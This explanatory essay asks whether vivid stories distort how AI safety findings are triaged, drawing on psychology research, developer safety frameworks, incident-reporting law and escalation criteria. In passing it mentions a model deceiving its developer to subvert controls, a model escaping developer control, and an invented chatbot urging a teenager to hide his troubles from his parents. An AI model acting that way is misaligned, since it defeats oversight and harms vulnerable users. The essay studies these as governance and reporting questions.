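# Does vivid storytelling distort how safety findings are triaged?

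## What is triage, and when does a story distort it?

Triage is the sorting of cases by urgency when there are too many to handle at once. The term is used mainly in medicine, but software engineers also apply it to bug reports. AI developers have to triage safety findings: the test results, incidents, complaints and monitoring signals that suggest a system has caused harm or could cause it. Psychologists have argued for decades that a concrete story about one person moves people more than a table of numbers does. If that holds for the people who sort safety findings, some findings get attention because of how they are written, while more urgent ones wait.

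In this invented example, a chatbot company's safety team receives two reports on the same morning. One is about Daniel, a sixteen-year-old, and includes his late-night messages, the chatbot's replies urging him to hide his troubles from his parents, and his mother's account of the weeks he then spent in hospital. The other is a monitoring table showing that a measure of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose very slightly across about a million users after a model update. The table contains no names, and the rise may come from a quirk in the software that labels the conversations. The team has to decide which report to take up first.

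### From report to staff time

In *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, Iserson and Moskop (2007) use the word "triage" only when resources are scarce, someone assesses each case individually, and that person follows an established plan. The plan matters most here, because without one there is no standard for judging whether a story has distorted a decision.

Triage of safety findings has roughly four stages. At intake, someone receives the report, merges it with any duplicates and records what happened and in which system. Scoring rates the finding's severity and likelihood. Escalation passes the worst findings to people who can pause a product or notify a regulator, and allocation assigns work to engineers and researchers. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 234 papers, describes a similar sequence for software faults, ending with a postmortem. Teams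 need a sequence because of the volume of reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, handles around 300 bug reports a day.

A story can influence triage from an early stage. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and found that most record only the model's name, although developers also need its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. When a form omits these details, the triager relies heavily on the reporter's narrative. Some automated severity raters that Zhao and colleagues review also use sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotional tone of a text, to detect urgency that the reporter did not state. An anguished report could therefore score higher than a flat one about the same fault before any human has read either.

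### A benchmark for priority

To show that a story pushed a finding too high, one needs some idea of how high it belonged. A simple benchmark is the harm that a day's work can be expected to prevent:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{probability the finding is real} \times \text{people affected} \times \text{harm per person} \times \text{share preventable}}{\text{cost}}$$

Iserson and Moskop's history shows that military surgeons arrived at several of these terms one at a time. Napoleon's chief surgeon, Dominique-Jean Larrey, treated the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank, a rule based on harm per person. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson argued for deferring those who would probably die with or without an operation, which added the share preventable. A surgical manual from the First World War added cost, with the rule that one urgent case may have to wait if treating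 it would take the time needed to treat a dozen others almost as urgent.

The closest published method is Intercom's *RICE* (2018), which is used in product management to choose which software features to build. It scores each feature by multiplying reach, impact and confidence, then dividing by effort.

Here are invented values for the two reports. The team thinks that about 200 users are in conversations like Daniel's, and it measures harm in arbitrary units.

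| | Daniel's case | Monitoring table |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the finding is real | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| People affected | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm per person | 10 | 0.05 |
| Share preventable | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cost in staff days | 10 | 20 |
| **Priority** | **90** | **150** |

The monitoring table scores higher. Now suppose that Daniel's story is so affecting that the team doubles its estimate of the harm per person, from 10 to 20. His case then scores 180 and goes first. Any overestimate of more than two-thirds would reverse the order. Smaller errors in several estimates can have the same effect. If the team overestimates the number of people affected, the harm per person and the preventable share by just a fifth each, the score rises to about 156, and nobody looking at a single estimate would notice much wrong.

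The order can also reverse without distortion. Suppose an analyst checks the labelling software, finds it less reliable than the team had assumed, and lowers the probability that the rise is real from 0.2 to 0.1. The monitoring table falls to 75, and Daniel's case rightly goes first. An outsider who learns only that the team chose Daniel's case cannot tell whether the story distorted the ranking or new evidence justified it. This is a persistent problem with evidence from real decisions, because teams often put the vivid case first and are sometimes right to do so.

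The inputs are also much less certain than the table suggests. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), data on deployment and use are missing or unpublished for most types of AI harm, and the framework gives no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. If the number of affected users could be anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million, the score in the monitoring table could be anywhere from 15 to 1,500. A company knows its own user numbers better than outsiders do, but its guesses about harm per person may be no more precise.

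The impact scale also affects the ranking. RICE allows only five values for impact, from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold range, whereas the harms in the example differ two-hundredfold. If Daniel's case gets a 3 for impact and the table gets 0.25, with everything else unchanged, the table outscores it by 750 to 27. A choice made in designing the form would then affect the ranking far more than a story could.

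The benchmark also makes a moral assumption, because it treats a grave harm to one person as equal to a slight harm to each of two hundred people. Many people would give the person in hospital extra weight, and that would not be an arithmetical error. Moskop and Iserson observe in *Triage in Medicine, Part II* that triage systems tend to promote life, health, efficiency and fairness, and to disregard autonomy and fidelity, the loyalty a doctor owes to a particular patient. Intercom warns against using its scores as a hard rule. The formula has a narrower use here, which is to make a team say which estimate changed and why.

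### What counts as distortion

A story distorts triage when the way it is told changes a finding's priority while the evidence stays the same. To test for this, someone could rewrite Daniel's report as an engineer's memo: user aged 16, thirty sessions, replies of this type in eleven of them, hospital admission confirmed, about 200 users in similar conversations. One team would get the original and a similar team would get the memo. If the teams put the case at different places in the queue, the way it was told caused the difference. The test also works in reverse. Someone could pick one user out of the million in the monitoring table and describe her evenings with the chatbot at length, without adding any evidence about whether the rise is real.

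Deciding what the memo must keep is hard because some of the detail in a story is evidence. If the transcript shows that the safeguards worked for forty messages and then failed, an engineer learns where to look, and a memo that omits this leaves out useful information as well as vivid detail. The mother's distress doesn't help locate the fault, but it does bear on how bad the harm was.

The rewrite strips out what psychologists call vividness. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) uses the standard definition by Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, under which information is vivid to the extent that it is emotionally interesting, concrete and easy to picture, and close to the audience in the senses, time or space. Experimenters have varied vividness by adding photographs, replacing abstract words with concrete ones, and comparing a personal story with a statistic.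 The last method may fail the rewriting test because a story and a statistic usually contain different evidence, so a participant who prefers the story might be responding to its content rather than its vividness.

Research of this kind usually reports results as *d* or *r*. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. By convention, small, medium and large effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for *d*, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for *r*, though *Meaningful Associations Redux* (Dick, Comer and colleagues, 2025) stresses that these labels depend on context. Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found an average effect of vividness on attitudes of *d* = 0.31, or an *r* of about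 0.15. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the vivid version would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the plain one about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if vividness had no effect. In a safety team, an effect of that size would probably reorder findings that were close in priority and leave most of the queue unchanged.

### Why a story might move a rank

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the participants picked first place for most of the letters, presumably because words that start with K are easier to recall. Tversky and Kahneman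 thought the habit reasonable, since frequent events are generally easier to remember. But it misleads when something other than frequency makes an example memorable, as a vivid report may. In the benchmark, availability would influence estimates of the probability and of the number of people affected. For example, a triager who has just read Daniel's messages might guess that there are 400 similar users when the estimate from the logs is 200.

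The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to do more for one identified person than for anonymous or statistical victims. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) illustrate it with Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 in donations. They point out that the same money could have saved many children through preventive care, which is hard to raise funds for.

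Their analysis separates four features of cases with an identified victim. The case is vivid. The harm is certain unless someone acts, while a statistical death is only probable. The victim is the whole group at risk, like one child in a well, and the decision comes after the accident rather than before it. Of these features, vividness is the one a rewrite most clearly removes. The benchmark already accounts for certainty, giving Daniel's case 0.9 and the monitoring table 0.2, so a team that favours his case to that extent because the harm is more certain is following the evidence.

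### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry that storytelling skews AI safety work combines three claims:

- Stories change the priority that people give to findings.
- They change it in a particular direction, towards consumer harms, meaning harm to an individual user that someone can trace to a particular event.
- The change is a mistake.

An experiment that gives two groups the same evidence in different words can support the claim that stories change priorities. It leaves open whether stories raise or lower the priority of catastrophic risks, because catastrophes make good stories too. Tversky and Kahneman expected that a film about an accidental nuclear war would temporarily make such a war seem more likely to viewers. They also cited a study in which people living on flood plains had trouble imagining floods unlike any they had experienced. In *Human biases and remedies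 in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) apply both ideas to AI. Developers and policymakers may underrate unprecedented disasters because nobody can remember one, yet someone who has just seen a film about killer robots may overrate them. Roy-Stang and Davies offer these opposing predictions for testing.

Calling the change in rank a mistake requires a further argument. If the same evidence gets two different ranks, at least one is wrong, but it could be the rank given to the plain version. A reader may pass over "hospital admission confirmed" without taking in what it involves. Jenni and Loewenstein hold that whether the change is a mistake depends partly on its cause. They find it hard to defend a policy of giving priority to victims because they are more familiar, all else being equal, since who gets help would then depend on media coverage. They are less sure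 about a preference for preventing certain deaths over merely probable ones, and allow that there may be good reasons to care how a risk is distributed.

### Catastrophic risks and diffuse harms

People who fear that stories draw attention away from "abstract" dangers often mean two different kinds of danger. A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would cause very large harm but has not yet occurred, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. A diffuse harm is small or hard to trace, affects many people, and shows up mainly in aggregate data. It may already be happening, as in the monitoring table.

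The benchmark is hard to apply to diffuse harms and catastrophic risks for different reasons. With a diffuse harm, the uncertain terms are the probability that the signal is real and the harm per person, and more data can narrow both. With a catastrophic risk, the harm is enormous and the probability is disputed. Raising that probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand multiplies the score by a hundred, and there may be no record of past cases to settle which figure is better. A catastrophe is also easier to turn into a story, because it has a plot even when it is fictional, whereas any one victim of a diffuse harm is only slightly worse off.

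Procedures have to treat them differently too. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose that some events, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control, should trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. They call diffuse harms "standing conditions", meaning low-severity harm across a large population, with no clear start and no single incident to investigate. Reviewing incidents one by one will miss these, while a rule that escalates whenever harm is present would stay triggered indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate, severity or distribution of the harm changes abnormally. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted made a related request for severity ratings that separate harm to individuals from harm to society.

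Consumer harm and diffuse harm can still be the same harm, recorded in different ways. Gomez and colleagues discuss, as one of their standing conditions, OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed warning signs of serious mental-health trouble. Any one of them could become the subject of a report like Daniel's. Daniel may be among the million users in the monitoring table, and if so, his story might lead the team to the aggregate finding instead of drawing staff away from it.

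## How do AI developers and regulators sort safety findings?

At a large AI developer, Daniel's case and the monitoring table would both start among the general reports about products. Leading developers run a separate process for catastrophic risks, with its own categories, tests and decision-makers. Developers must also report some incidents to a government, and public databases record incidents that become known outside the company. Across these channels, the way a finding is told generally matters more where people use their judgement to decide what happens next than where they follow a fixed rule.

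### Frameworks for catastrophic risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from an AI capability to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in that form, or at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

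Neither of the two invented reports would qualify. A teenager's hospital stay is far below the bar for severity, and so are 200 similar cases. The monitoring table covers a million people, but it shows a slight rise in emotional dependence, which is not a grave injury. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The bar keeps moving stories about individual users from drawing attention away from catastrophic risks, but it also excludes diffuse harms, however many people they affect.

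The choice of categories is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 because its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles them through product rules and investigations of misuse. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, includes "harmful manipulation" and sets a much lower threshold for severity of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A finding about political manipulation could therefore fall under one framework and outside the other, however vividly it is described.

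Within a tracked area, escalation depends mainly on tests. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated evaluations with preset thresholds. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or experts' attempts to misuse the model. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. One with "Critical" capability needs them during development, and OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

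In August 2026 OpenAI applied this process to Astra, a model it had not yet released. Based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattacks. The threshold concerns what a model can do, so OpenAI did not have to wait for an attack. By September it had gathered more evidence and designated the model Critical in its *Path to Astra*.

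In the last, less mechanical steps, the advisory group weighs all the available evidence as well as the scores, then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. A vivid demonstration could carry extra weight here. For instance, an expert's account of watching a model take over a hospital's network might impress the group more than a success rate from the same test. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

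Anthropic relies more on written argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Other harms fall under the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The policy has four capability thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The research threshold includes a numerical test, a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. But Anthropic generally no longer specifies in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that the risk is under control.

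Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They also need approval from the board and from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

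Test scores don't always settle a safety question, and arguments leave more room for persuasive writing than scores do. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its research thresholds increasingly required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Review by colleagues should catch a well-written report with thin evidence, but outside checks are weaker. Anthropic requires external review only in certain cases, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company's reports still rely largely on its own disclosures.

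In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a tier of Tracked Capability Levels below its Critical Capability Levels. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that reaching the lower tier prompts an assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk. This reduces the incentive to dramatise a worrying test result, because it can get some attention without anyone having to argue that it is already critical.

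METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in most of the company policies it compared, and found conditions for halting development in eight of them.

### How companies handle everything else

Companies describe their procedures for handling reports of ordinary product harms in much less detail. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for a wide range of incidents, including those it must report by law. According to the OpenAI governance framework, the company can learn of an incident through automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, external reporting forms, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Investigators look for the cause and determine the extent of the harm.

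A well-told case can also reach a developer through the press. If Daniel's mother gets no useful reply to a support ticket, she can contact a newspaper, and the reporter's questions may reach staff who never saw the ticket. Newspapers are much less likely to write about a small rise in a monitoring table, which outsiders can't see anyway. However, a finding that gets noticed isn't necessarily ranked high. OpenAI's framework does not include the severity scale, so outsiders can't tell how the company weighs one hospital admission against a small change in a million users, or whether press attention affects the rating.

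Anthropic's plans from 2024 describe part of how it would handle jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic expected to find them through automated monitoring and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Staff would patch each flaw or, if that took too long, adjust the model's instructions in the meantime. Human reviewers would handle borderline cases. The plans give the order of work but no severity scale, so they do not show which of two jailbreaks staff would fix first.

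Employees can also raise findings. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, and it promptly informs the board of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI began introducing a new process for internal safety reports in September 2026.

The largest gap in the public documents is how companies divide staff between catastrophic risks and product harms. Anthropic's policy makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for seeing that the policy has sufficient resources, but neither that policy nor OpenAI's governance framework contains a formula for dividing staff. Even basic facts about staffing can be hard for outsiders to establish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team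 in July, which OpenAI disputes. If a run of moving consumer cases drew engineers away from work on catastrophic risks, outsiders might never know, because every capability threshold could stay the same.

### What the law requires developers to report

The EU's AI Act has two reporting regimes. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in critical infrastructure. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on which it depends. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind the main chatbots, have applied since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet them. The deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident and of the AI's part in it:

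| Type of incident | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days | 15 days |

These rules give harm to an individual priority over harm spread across many people, however plainly the company describes the case. One death linked to a chatbot triggers a ten-day deadline, but a slight rise in emotional dependence among a million users triggers no deadline unless someone can identify a person whose health it has seriously harmed.

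The way a case is described can still affect whether staff decide it qualifies. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious harm to a person's health". Daniel's weeks in hospital would probably count. A user who slept badly and dropped out of school is harder to classify, and a detailed account from the family might persuade staff that the case qualifies.

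California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves less to interpretation. Developers of the most powerful models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also submit reports, but a moving account does not change the legal definition. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risks at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Daniel's case would almost certainly fall outside the law, although separate chatbot laws, passed after users' deaths, address cases more like his.

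Precise numerical thresholds can exclude serious findings as well as weak ones. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but meets neither of the law's thresholds. The law also refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding up many small ones. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the EU's rules for financial firms, which require them to combine computer failures that share a cause. Those rules also use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

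Catastrophic risks face a different obstacle, because most of the legal definitions require harm to have already happened. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) as a critical incident only once it has led to actual harm. Gomez and colleagues read just one provision in SB 53 or the AI Act as clearly applying without confirmed harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The Code of Practice comes closer to an early warning with its five-day deadline for serious breaches.

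The developer is often the only party that can see a danger before it causes harm, but Gomez and colleagues observe that developers also have the least incentive to report it. For some risks, nobody sees every step that leads to harm. A company might notice that a user got help with a biological weapon but have no way of knowing what the user did next. If the law requires a report only after harm occurs, the company can decide that it has nothing to report.

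### Incident databases and the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect cases from outside the companies. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, where editors review it and attach reports, mostly news articles. The OECD monitor uses software to find and group relevant news coverage. Neither can order an investigation, but policymakers and researchers can use both as evidence of which harms are common.

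News coverage is an uneven sample of harm. Journalists need an event to report and usually someone to interview. They could get a story from Daniel's family but not from the monitoring table, which would enter a database only if the company published it or someone leaked it. A count of incidents can therefore make identifiable consumer harms look more common, relative to diffuse ones, than they are.

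The number of records is also a poor guide to the size of a harm. In Gomez and colleagues' set of cases, the entry for psychological harm from chatbots has one database record, although it includes OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 users a week show warning signs. A group of Russian influence campaigns has four. Ranking problems by number of records would put the influence campaigns first, regardless of how many people each problem affected.

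The database accepts alleged harms, and its editors have developed labels for how confident they are that AI caused each one. This lets them list a case before it is investigated while warning readers that the cause is uncertain. The editors also report persistent difficulty with harms that build up across many small events, because the database is organized by incident.

News reports can still reveal things that no company's monitoring would catch. Gomez and colleagues note that investigators pieced together the Russian campaigns from intelligence work, journalism and audits by outside groups. Even if all AI developers had shared their data, they would not have seen the pattern.

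### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez and colleagues designed an escalation framework after comparing AI law with rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. The framework is for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, not which bug a company should fix first. The possible outcomes are "escalate" (governments need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) and "discard" (no international response is needed).

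The table below applies the criteria to Daniel's case and the monitoring table. The answers are rough because both cases are invented and several steps require judgement.

| Criterion | Question to answer | Daniel's case | Monitoring table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI contribute, and how certain is that? | Probably, given the transcripts | Unclear until someone checks the labelling |
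| 2. Scope | Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use? | No | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal the model, or did its developer lose control? | No | No |
| 4. Pattern | Do recent incidents share the same cause? | Yes, about 200 conversations | Possibly, across many users |
| 5. Harm | Is there a recognised harm, and is it severe or catastrophic? | Recognised, but probably not severe enough | Hard to place on the scale |
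| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? | Perhaps, if the chatbot is available abroad | Yes, for as long as the harm continues |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No | No |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape expose a flaw that could cause harm elsewhere? | No, the harm happened | No |

Both would probably end as alerts if the chatbot operates in several countries, and might otherwise be discarded. The third criterion is the main protection against catastrophic risks. Findings that meet it are escalated directly, even if no one has confirmed harm, much as international health rules require countries to report any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify this exception where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.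 A dry log entry showing that someone had copied a model's weights would be escalated as fast as a dramatic account of the theft.

The first criterion can exclude even a very dramatic case. Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten incidents, and it escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. One discarded case concerned an allegation that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user, who later carried out a school shooting. The AI might have helped detect the danger but had not caused the attack, so the case failed the causation test. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin also went no further, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. These rules keep an event from being escalated just because it is shocking, but they can also leave real failures to some other procedure, as in the school case.

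The causation test is much harder to apply to psychological harm. It may be impossible to tell from any single conversation whether the user would have become ill without the chatbot. Detailed transcripts are useful evidence, but a reader can mistake a coherent story for proof of cause. Daniel's messages might show that the chatbot told him to hide his troubles, but not whether he would have been in hospital that month anyway.

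The fourth criterion partly offsets this by grouping cases that share a technical cause, a capability or a context. Gomez and colleagues applied it to the image generator of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Any one image might have scored two or three out of five for severity, but they scored the set at four or five. For Daniel, grouping would shift attention from how moving his story is to whether the other 200 conversations went wrong in the same way.

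When Gomez and colleagues used the severity scale's numerical descriptions, neither the image case nor the psychological cases reached Level 4, the minimum for "severe", in any single category of harm. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no method for combining those scores. The team nonetheless escalated both after considering the harm as a whole. That may well have been right, but it relied on their judgement, and the accounts of deaths and hospital stays that accompanied the figures could influence other assessors more.

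They suggest adjusting severity for the vulnerability of the people affected. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but don't use this information in incident scores. If they did, Daniel's age would count the same whether it appeared in his mother's letter or in a field on a form. The adjustment would use relevant facts that triagers now tend to learn through stories.

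### Monitoring for abnormal changes

Grouping works less well for a standing condition, such as the dependence in the monitoring table, because it would meet the criterion for international spread indefinitely. Gomez and colleagues offer an alternative from finance, which they call tolerance-based monitoring, that escalates only when there is an abnormal change.

A bank expects to lose some money to fraud, so it tracks the usual rate and escalates when losses exceed a preset limit. An AI developer could do the same with signs of emotional dependence or psychosis. It would respond to a sudden jump, a sustained rise over a set period, or a rate above a fixed limit for a particular harm.

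By OpenAI's figure, 0.07% of weekly users show warning signs. Suppose the company decides to escalate if that rate rises by a tenth, which would mean about 50,000 more people a week. In a random sample of a million users, it would expect to find about 700 with warning signs at the usual rate and 770 after the rise. Chance typically moves the count by about 26, so a rise of 70 would stand out. In a sample of 100,000, the expected count would go from 70 to 77, but chance would typically move it by about 8, so the company could easily miss the rise or escalate when the rate hadn't changed.

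The calculation gives the same result whether or not staff have just read Daniel's story. People still have to choose which harms to measure and how large a rise to tolerate, and a well-publicised death could influence both choices. Setting the limits in advance would at least prevent staff from lowering them for a particular case.

Before developers could set limits, they would have to agree on what to count. OpenAI reports signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a chatbot weakens a user's judgement. It found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two measures overlap, but nobody can combine them or use one to check the other. Developers would also need continuous measurements, because both studies were one-offs.

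Until companies share definitions and data, each will in effect choose its own baseline. A baseline can also hide a harm that was already serious when monitoring began. If 500,000 users a week showed warning signs at the start, a company that watched only for increases would get no alarm as long as the number stayed there. A fixed limit would catch this, but someone would have to decide where to set it.

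## Does one identified victim move people more than many anonymous ones?

Daniel's report is about one boy, while the monitoring table covers a million unnamed users. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same contrast in 1968 when writing about the value of preventing deaths. In a passage that Jenni and Loewenstein quote, he imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He predicted that strangers would swamp the post office with small coins to save her. But few would reach for their chequebooks, he thought, if they read that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts would deteriorate and cause "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths".

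Schelling called the girl's life an individual life and the patients' lives statistical ones. He reported no experiment, and his two cases differ in more than whether the victim is identified. For instance, the girl will certainly die soon without the operation, whereas nobody can say which patients the tax would save. Nearly thirty years later, Jenni and Loewenstein tried to find out which of the differences mattered.

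### Four possible causes

They tested the four features that set identified victims apart, listed in the table below. For each feature, they wrote a pair of scenarios with the same number of lives at stake. They then asked 86 people, many of them students, to rate how much attention each scenario deserved, and separated the paired scenarios so that the comparison was not obvious.

| Possible cause | Scenario expected to rank higher | Scenario compared with it | Rated the expected one higher | Rated the other higher | Rated them equal |
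|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | A young secretary on her way to see her parents needs a helicopter rescue | "A person" needs the same rescue | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | Contaminated yogurt will kill exactly 10 customers | 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of dying | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Proportion saved | A programme saves all 25 people who die each year at one interchange | A programme saves 25 of the 50,000 who die each year on US roads | 44 | 13 | 29 |
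| Timing | A pesticide has already poisoned someone | A pesticide is about to poison someone | 12 | 24 | 50 |

The proportion of people saved was the only factor that influenced most participants. Another 41 participants saw each pair side by side, and 21 of them still preferred to save 25 out of 25 people, while 3 preferred to save 25 out of 50,000. The preference for preventing certain deaths almost disappeared in that format, which suggests that people don't endorse it once they notice it.

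Jenni and Loewenstein were surprised that vividness had failed to show an effect, so they tried a stronger version on visitors to Pittsburgh's airport. A news story described someone trapped in a collapsed car park, and readers said how strongly they would support closing a busy highway whose vibrations might endanger the victim. Some read only about "a man" or "a woman". Others learned the victim's age, job and family circumstances, and some of those also saw a photograph. The extra detail made no significant difference. The proportion saved mattered again. Readers gave a pedestrian bridge higher priority when the two deaths it would prevent were 2 of 4 at that junction than when they were 2 of 1,700 in the state, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

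Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the identifiable victim effect might be mostly a preference for saving a large share of some group. Jessica McClure, the child in the well, was a group of one, so rescuing her saved the whole group. They conceded that readers may have preferred a programme that ends all deaths at one interchange because they found it more believable. But if they are right about the effect, the writer of a safety report can raise its priority without telling a story, by choosing which group to compare the victims with. The 200 users in conversations like Daniel's could be described as everyone who switched on a particular feature or as a tiny fraction of the chatbot's customers, and the expected harm would be the same.

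Besides group size, whether the victim has already been chosen seems to matter. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, ran a game in which some players lost their money and luckier players could give them some of theirs. The givers knew the recipients only by number. They gave more when someone had already drawn the recipient's number than when the draw was still to come. An appeal for Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for poor families, also raised more with the wording that the family "has been selected" than with "will be selected", although donors learned nothing about the family in either case.

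### Rokia and the millions

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic produced some of the most widely cited evidence for the effect in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey, then handed each a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other listed food shortages affecting millions of people in four African countries. People gave an average of $2.83 in response to Rokia's story and $1.17 in response to the figures.

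Those averages come from the half of the participants who got only the letter. The other half first read a brief lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, with Jessica as the example. In that group the two averages were closer because the average gift for Rokia fell to $1.36, while the average for the statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26.

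Small and colleagues worried that the wording of their first experiment had hinted that people give too much to identified victims, so in a second experiment they told some participants that people react "more" to individuals and others that people react "less" to statistics. The wording made no significant difference. In a third experiment, they added the figures about millions of people to Rokia's letter, and the average gift dropped from $2.38 to $1.43. In the last experiment, participants either did arithmetic or wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby" before reading the appeal. Those who did arithmetic gave less to Rokia, but neither exercise changed what people gave to statistical victims.

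Small and colleagues favour the explanation that Rokia arouses sympathy at once and deliberation then weakens it, whereas figures arouse little sympathy. Their data only partly support this. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures, but their feelings predicted their gifts more closely. Small and colleagues hold that there is no correct amount to give, and they do not say that $2.83 was too much. They add that charities which stopped using individual victims might raise less money for everyone.

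### One child or eight

Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) tested whether names and faces would help a group as much as an individual. Participants read about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive drug, and some participants also saw the children's names, ages and photographs. People offered more money for one identified child than for eight identified children. Without these details, the number of children made no difference to how much people offered.

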